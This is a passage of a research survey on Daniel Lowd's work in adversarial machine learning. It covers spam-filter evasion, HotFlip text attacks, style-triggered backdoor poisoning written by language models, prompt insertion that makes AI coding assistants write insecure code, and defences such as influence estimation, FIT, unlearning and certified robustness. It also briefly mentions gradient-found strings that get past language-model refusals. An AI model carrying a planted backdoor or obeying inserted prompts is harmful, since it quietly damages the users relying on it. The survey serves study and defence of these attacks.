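Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this algorithm on two filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy (also known as logistic regression), which sets its weights jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. Each had about 290,000 features and a threshold that blocked 10 per cent of legitimate email, although inconsistent labels made this rate look higher than it was. The simulated attacker could change only ordinary English words from one of three lists. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

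| Filter | Words available | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 at random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
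| Maximum entropy | 1,000 at random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

The median cost was always within 17 per cent of the minimum. The highest cost was 50 per cent above the minimum, and the proof allows up to 100 per cent. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which made up 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent against maximum entropy. In those runs, swapping words between the bodies of the two starting messages never changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

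The number of test messages is a bigger obstacle. With the full dictionary, the attacker typically needed more than 100,000 to disguise one spam message, and in the worst case more than 6 million. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to use few messages.

They also acknowledged that the theory idealises the attacker's position, since its attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can create an example with any combination of them. The experiment is more realistic in this respect because the attacker could mostly change only words that are easy to guess. In both, however, the classifier gives consistent answers and never changes. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is updated.

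### Good word attacks

In their other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that a spammer could add to any message. They used the same Hotmail data and the same two types of filter.

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so many spammers were already using them. The most common English words helped, but it usually took over 1,000 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The best guesses were words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which Lowd and Meek found by comparing a public archive of spam with several collections of text. It took 112 words from Reuters news articles to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, to get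 half past a maximum entropy filter.

The paper's main result, that 150 words or fewer will defeat either filter without feedback, depends on choosing the right collection of words. The best collection for each filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who used the Reuters words against the maximum entropy filter would have needed 735. Without feedback, the spammer can't know which collection to use.

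A spammer who can send test messages through the filter doesn't have to guess which words are good. In the simpler method, the spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks and adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A slower method finds the good words with the largest weights by testing them against words typical of spam. If a message containing both a good word and a spam word still gets through, the good word has the larger weight.

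| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best collection | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Good words with the largest weights | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

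When not under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes. But nine well-chosen words were enough to get half of its blocked spam through, because it relied heavily on a few features. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, on a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam through. Lowd and Meek trained another version with smaller weights. Each attack then took 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

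Lowd and Meek doubted that a filter could stop the attack by looking for lists of unrelated words, since a spammer could find paragraphs full of good words on the internet. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would not help much either, because the spammer could repeat each test and average the results. The only effective remedy they found was frequent retraining. In their test, good words cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 to 99.9 per cent. They then retrained the filters with examples of the altered spam, which they duplicated to give them more influence. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

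This defence works only while spammers keep using words that the filter has already seen in spam. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the search for new words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed that retraining helps but looked for a defence that doesn't depend on it. Their best filter splits each message into words typical of spam, neutral words and words typical of legitimate email, and blocks the message if any part looks like spam. The added words end up in the legitimate part, so they can't offset the words in the other parts.

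To test it, they added 500 good words to half of the spam in a public collection. The proportion of spam that the filter caught fell by 3.7 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. Without an attack, the new filter caught slightly less spam than logistic regression. When the attacker knew the training data and the chosen features exactly, Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of their filters defeated for practical purposes, although the new one held up best.

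### Training classifiers to expect an attack

At Oregon, Lowd continued to study attacks while his group began to build defences. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) had extended the theory from linear classifiers to any classifier for which either the blocked or the accepted examples form a convex set, a region without dents or holes. They found that an attacker can get close to the minimal cost without reconstructing the boundary. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studied unions and intersections of linear classifiers, such as a filter that blocks a message if any of several classifiers flags it. Although the combined boundary is no longer a single straight line, Lowd reports on his research page that such classifiers can be vulnerable to similar attacks.

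The defences dealt with collective classification, which labels linked objects together. If two web pages link to each other, for example, they are more likely to have the same topic. Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, trained such a classifier for an attacker who can change up to D yes-or-no features, such as the words on the pages. The classifier scores each possible set of labels by adding up the weights for the words on each page and for links between pages with the same label. Training looks for small weights that satisfy this condition for every wrong set of labels y and every altered set of features x′ with at most D changes:

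score(x′, correct labels) − score(x′, y) ≥ (number of wrong labels in y) − ξ

The correct labels must score higher than any others even after the worst possible attack, and by a wider margin against answers that are more wrong. The term ξ allows for violations, and training keeps it small. There are too many conditions to check individually, but it is enough to satisfy the one the classifier comes closest to violating or violates most. Finding that condition is a maximisation problem inside the minimisation problem of choosing the weights. Torkamani and Lowd replaced the maximisation with an equivalent minimisation, which left a single problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time. If there are only two labels, the weights are guaranteed to be optimal.

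They tested the method on artificial networks, political blogs and Reuters articles, with a simulated attacker who knew all the weights. It made the fewest errors in almost every comparison. In a longer report with the same title, Torkamani (2013) also measured the error rate when there was no attack. Preparing for an attacker who could change 20 per cent of the features raised that rate by less than 1 per cent on two datasets and slightly lowered it on the blogs. The ordinary collective classifier did well against weak attacks, but once the attacker had caused enough blogs to be misclassified, the errors spread through the links and it did worse than a classifier that ignored the links.

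This attacker has the perfect knowledge that Lowd and Meek had called unrealistic in 2005. That is a cautious assumption for a defence, because an attacker who knows less should do less damage. A more serious limitation is that the attacker cannot add or remove links. Web spammers do this, and Torkamani used their fake links as an example of why the problem matters. Zhou and Vorobeychik later developed a defence against such attacks for the same kind of model in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (2020).

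On the political blogs, training against an attacker had also made the weights more even, whereas the ordinary classifier gave a few words very large weights. This resembles regularisation, the standard practice of penalising large weights so that a model does not fit the quirks of its training data. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) had already proved that regularisation is equivalent to a form of robust training for support vector machines, which are classifiers that keep the widest possible margin between two categories.

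A linear classifier with continuous features shows the idea. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to r, the most that the score can change is

r Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With weights of 2, 1.5 and −3 and r = 0.1, the worst case is 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.65. Penalising the total size of the weights can therefore protect against it. If the attacker instead has a fixed total to spread over all the features, the best choice is to put it all on the feature with the largest weight in absolute value, so the penalty should depend on that weight alone.

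In *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, Torkamani and Lowd (2014) extended the equivalence to models that predict many connected labels at once. The result covers attackers whose possible changes form an ellipsoid or a polyhedron (a shape with flat sides), so designers can make such a model robust by choosing the right penalty, without simulating an attacker during training. It is also consistent with the 2005 experiment, in which smaller weights made the maximum entropy filter harder to beat. The designer still has to decide in advance how large an attack to prepare for.

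### Place in the history of the field

In *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli traced adversarial machine learning to the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues and the two by Lowd and Meek that followed. They described the altered spam in these papers as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. Researchers often date the field to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a deep neural network misidentify an image, but Biggio and Roli called this date a misconception. They had worked on adversarial attacks before 2014, so they benefit from the earlier date, but the publication record supports it. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had a workshop on the subject in 2007.

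Spammers were already using the good word attack when Lowd and Meek studied it. Lowd and Meek cited two earlier papers on it, both from 2004. John Graham-Cumming had proposed sending thousands of messages with random words to see which got through, and Wittel and Wu had tested a list of common English words. Lowd and Meek added measurements of how many words and queries different attacks need. Their more lasting contribution was to define the attacker's problem precisely, which let Nelson and others prove further results about it.

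Biggio and Roli also cite *Adversarial Learning* as pioneering work on black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's answers. Researchers later used such attacks against deep networks. Biggio and Roli point out that even these attackers know something about the features, such as that an image classifier works on pixels, which makes one of Lowd and Meek's idealisations seem less unrealistic. However, the guarantees of near-minimal cost don't apply to deep networks, which generally lack the linear boundary, or at least convex region, that the guarantees require.

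## Attacks on text models and the influence of training data

The spammer in Lowd's papers with Meek could see only whether a message got through. From 2017, Lowd and his students studied more powerful attackers, including some who know every weight in a neural network and others who tamper with its training data. The group also looked for ways to trace a bad prediction to the training examples that caused it and to undo those examples' effect.

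### HotFlip

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a neural network that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. The network classed a story about the centenary of Soweto as world news, with 57 per cent confidence. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", it classed the story as science and technology, with 95 per cent confidence.

An attacker could find such a change by trying them all, but a text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single replacements. HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement at once from the gradient, the list of slopes that also guides training. Each slope is the rate at which the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, rises with one of the input numbers. The network represents a character as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for every other letter. Replacing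 letter a with letter b lowers one number from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the loss J is

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

If the slope is 0.7 for b and −0.2 for a, the estimate is 0.9. The attacker picks the replacement with the highest estimate. The estimate is inexact because slopes describe tiny changes, and swapping a letter is a larger one. When a text needs several changes, HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising sequences.

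The network was trained on 120,000 stories from AG News, a standard collection. HotFlip could change up to 10 per cent of the characters in a story. For more than nine in ten of the stories tested, its changes led the network to give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence. People were much harder to fool, with a median accuracy of 87.5 per cent on ordinary stories and 85.7 per cent on altered ones.

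Using the gradient makes these attacks fast to compute, so Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new ones throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. They compared this method with two other kinds of adversarial training.

| Training | Errors on ordinary stories | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
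| With noise in the network's internal representation of characters | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples improved the model's performance even on unaltered text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed this remaining vulnerability mainly to the weaker attack they used in training, which chose all its changes from a single gradient to save time.

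Models that read whole words were less vulnerable than character-level models. When the attack could only swap words for others of similar meaning, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on just 2 per cent of the sentences it had classified correctly. A character-level network has to compute a representation for any string, so its representation of a misspelling can be close to that of an unrelated word, as "loral" was to "moral" and "coral".

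Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou then applied the idea to translation in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They cited a news report that Israel had arrested a Palestinian because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them". According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), HotFlip also inspired work on universal triggers, short strings that cause errors when added to many texts. Researchers have since used gradient-guided searches to find strings that make large language models answer requests they were trained to refuse.

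For the REACT project on tracing disguised text to its source, Lowd's group needed many altered texts made by known methods. *TCAB* (2022) provides more than 1.5 million successful attacks, which the group made by running twelve attack methods against three classifiers on six datasets. Human annotators checked whether the original labels still fit the altered texts. A program can learn from the collection to detect an attack and identify the method, but it will have difficulty identifying a method that is missing from its training data. The group therefore made it easy to add new methods to the collection.

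### Planted texts and hidden prompts

HotFlip alters the text given to a trained model, whereas a backdoor attack plants texts in the model's training data. The group's recent papers study clean-label backdoors, in which every planted text is correctly labeled, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. A style of writing triggers the model's errors, so there is no odd word to search for either.

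In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), a language model wrote the planted texts in styles such as those of the Bible or Generation Z. Without a defence, the trigger worked on AG News stories 96 to 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the style. Four of the five existing defences made almost no difference. The fifth, CUBE, cut the success rate to 14 per cent for one style but only to 73 per cent for another. The paper's own defence, also called REACT, was more consistent, cutting the rate to between 31 and 38 per cent for every style.

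In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), You and Lowd tested subtler features of style. Without a defence, nine of their eleven attack variants succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the AG News dataset, and the weakest succeeded 42 per cent of the time. A defence called BadActs reduced the success rate of all eleven to 17 per cent or less. On a second dataset, Blog, every variant still succeeded more than 77 per cent of the time against BadActs, so a defence that works on one kind of text may not work as well on another.

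An attacker may not need the training data. In *MaPPing Your Model* (2024), Heibel and Lowd studied AI programming assistants and found that someone who can insert text into an assistant's prompt, the instructions it works from, can usually get it to write code with security holes. The code still works about as well as before, which makes the tampering harder to notice. The largest and most capable models they tested were the most at risk. Since users never see the inserted text, Heibel and Lowd thought the best defence was to make these systems more transparent.

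### Measuring the influence of an example

If planted examples look ordinary, a defender can search for them by their effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, surveyed the ways of measuring how much each training example contributes to a prediction. The simplest measure is leave-one-out influence:

influence = loss without the example − loss with the example

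Both losses are for the same test prediction. If a spam filter's loss on a message is 0.9 when it trains without a certain email and 0.4 when it trains with it, that email has an influence of 0.5. A positive influence means the training example improved the prediction, and a negative influence means it made the prediction worse.

Measuring the effect of each of 50,000 examples takes 50,001 rounds of training, and few organisations can afford to train the largest models even once. Two networks trained on the same data can also differ in their predictions by chance, so isolating the effect of a single example requires averaging over many runs. Halving the error of that average takes four times as many runs.

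One remedy is to leave out many examples at a time. Feldman and Zhang do this with a method the survey calls Downsampling, which trains each model on a random 70 per cent of the data. The influence of an example is the average loss of the models trained without it minus the average loss of those trained with it. Every model helps estimate the influence of every example, so 4,000 models were enough for a set of 50,000 images.

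Other methods use gradients to avoid retraining. Koh and Liang's influence functions estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly less in training:

influence ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here n is the number of training examples, g_i and g_test are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the test example, and H describes how the loss curves around the final weights. TracIn instead follows the model through training. Each step on a training example moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. If the test example's gradient points the same way, the step improves the test prediction too. The most practical version of TracIn adds up this agreement over a selection of saved stages t, each with learning rate η_t:

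influence ≈ Σ_t η_t (g_i · g_test)

These shortcuts can make the estimates unreliable. The mathematics of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and deep networks generally violate both assumptions. Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the estimates varied with the width and depth of the network and even with the choice of test example. Bae and colleagues replied that researchers had been checking the estimates against the wrong quantity, the result of retraining from scratch. In their view, influence functions predict what removing an example would do if the model's other predictions had to stay close to what they were. This interpretation justifies the mathematics, but defenders still lack a reliable way to predict what retraining would change.

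Influence is also hard to estimate because training examples affect predictions jointly. If a dataset contains several near-copies of an example, removing one changes little because the others remain, but removing them all could reverse the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd concluded that most estimates are at best a guide to an example's "possible influence".

### Finding the target of an attack

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found a flaw in all the main gradient methods. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as aeroplanes. The networks called every new zero an aeroplane, whereas their answers were close to random when trained without the added images, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard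 estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

This happened because the networks had learned the zeros too well. A gradient is large when the model is wrong or unsure and small when it is confident and correct. For a standard two-way classifier, one factor in the gradient is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.4 for an example with p = 0.6 and 0.001 for one with p = 0.999, so, all else being equal, the second example's estimated influence is 400 times smaller. Planted examples tend to be similar and easy to learn, so their gradients soon become small. Mislabelled or unusual examples keep large gradients and can appear influential for every prediction.

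Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, which they call renormalising, is to divide each gradient by its own length. Only its direction then counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a measure called GAS:

GAS = Σ_t η_t (g_i · g_test) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_test‖)

Renormalising improved all the estimators in the test with zeros, by a factor of up to 25 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and GAS did best. Renormalising also helped when there was no attack. Removing the examples that the renormalised estimators ranked highest changed a prediction at least as often as removing those ranked highest by the original estimators.

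The correction makes it possible to identify an attack's target. Suppose a retailer plants training examples so that a spam filter will block a competitor's emails. Most predictions depend weakly on many training examples, but the prediction for a competitor's email will depend strongly on a few. Hammoudeh and Lowd's system, FIT, calculates the influence of training examples on each prediction the defender wants to check, and flags predictions with an unusual number of very high influences. It then removes the responsible examples and retrains the model, repeating both steps until the flagged prediction changes.

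They tested FIT on four published attacks. It identified the targets almost perfectly in three, and in the fourth, image poisoning, it usually ranked the true target first. The next table shows how well the clean-up worked with GAS when the defender already knew one target.

| Attack | Success before clean-up | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
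| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The clean-up continues until the attack fails on the known target, so the effect on other targets is better evidence of how well it works. Cleaning up after one target reduced the speech backdoor's success rate across all its targets from 100 to 4.7 per cent, and the image backdoor's from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent.

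Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested GAS against an attacker who knew about it and designed poisoned images to evade it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for finding the planted images fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the score for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78. These results are encouraging, though the attacker had to use an approximation of GAS because the exact calculation was infeasible. GAS can fail if the planted examples are very few, make up a large part of the data (10 per cent, say), or appear no more influential than clean ones. The tests also came before the group developed backdoors written by language models.

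### Removing examples from trees

Retraining a model after every clean-up is slow, and there are other reasons to remove data, such as privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their records. In *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020), Jonathan Brophy and Lowd introduced DaRE forests, a type of random forest that can remove the influence of a training example without being retrained from scratch. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples with a series of questions, such as whether a customer is over 40.

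During training, a DaRE tree stores counts at each question showing how well that question and a few alternatives separate the categories. To delete an example, the program follows its path down the tree and updates the counts. If the current question is still the best, nothing else there needs to change. If an alternative now does better, the program rebuilds the tree only from that point down. Questions near the top take the most work to replace because the most data passes through them, so the program can choose those at random. Random questions hardly depend on the data, so they rarely need replacing, and the questions further down make up for most of the lost accuracy.

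Brophy and Lowd counted how many examples they could delete from a forest in the time it took to retrain it once, and took the geometric mean over 14 datasets. In the harder test, an adversary repeatedly drew 1,000 examples and deleted the one that forced the most rebuilding.

| Accuracy given up for random questions (at most) | Random deletions | Adversary's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| None (no random questions) | 257 | 52 |
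| 0.1 points | 366 | 79 |
| 0.25 points | 494 | 102 |
| 0.5 points | 681 | 139 |
| 1 point | 1,272 | 263 |

On a physics dataset of 11 million examples, retraining took 1.3 hours, while deleting an example from a DaRE forest took 0.28 seconds on average. The gain varied widely, and on one dataset the version without random questions was only six times faster than retraining. Storing the counts also takes memory, and the data and forest together needed 6 to 26 times as much as with a standard forest.

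The deletion is exact, so the resulting forest is statistically the same as one trained without the example. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), by other researchers, also classifies the method as exact. Exact deletion protects the person whose data was deleted against anyone who inspects the new model, but Brophy and Lowd warned that someone with both the old and new models may be able to work out what was deleted.

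Fast deletion also reduces the computation needed to measure leave-one-out influence in forests, since one can delete an example and see what changes. Boosted trees, which are trained in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, need other methods. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted two methods from neural networks. BoostIn is a version of TracIn, and TREX breaks a prediction down into contributions from training examples, based on how similarly the trees process each of them and the example being predicted.

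Differential privacy is another way to protect people in the training data. Brophy and Lowd considered it stricter than unlearning requires and noted that random forests trained with it often predict poorly. Lowd returned to differential privacy in the 2025 paper on student knowledge.

### Certified defences

FIT worked in tests, but it isn't guaranteed to stop future attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a prediction. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) extends such proofs from categories to numbers, such as house prices. Suppose 11 models learn from separate parts of the data and the system reports their median prediction. If nine of them predict a price below $500,000, an attacker must corrupt at least four of those nine to push the median above that. Each planted example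 can reach only one model, so the median stays below $500,000 if the attacker plants three or fewer.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides up the features instead of the examples. Each model uses only its own share of the features, and the models vote, so an attacker who alters one feature, in the training data or in a new input, can change only one vote. On one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's datasets, 11 models had an accuracy of 78.5 per cent, and the median guarantee covered two altered features. An older method, randomised ablation, guaranteed only one, with an accuracy of at most 67.6 per cent. A single model with no guarantee had an accuracy of 88 per cent, so the 11 voting models made nearly twice as many errors as it did.
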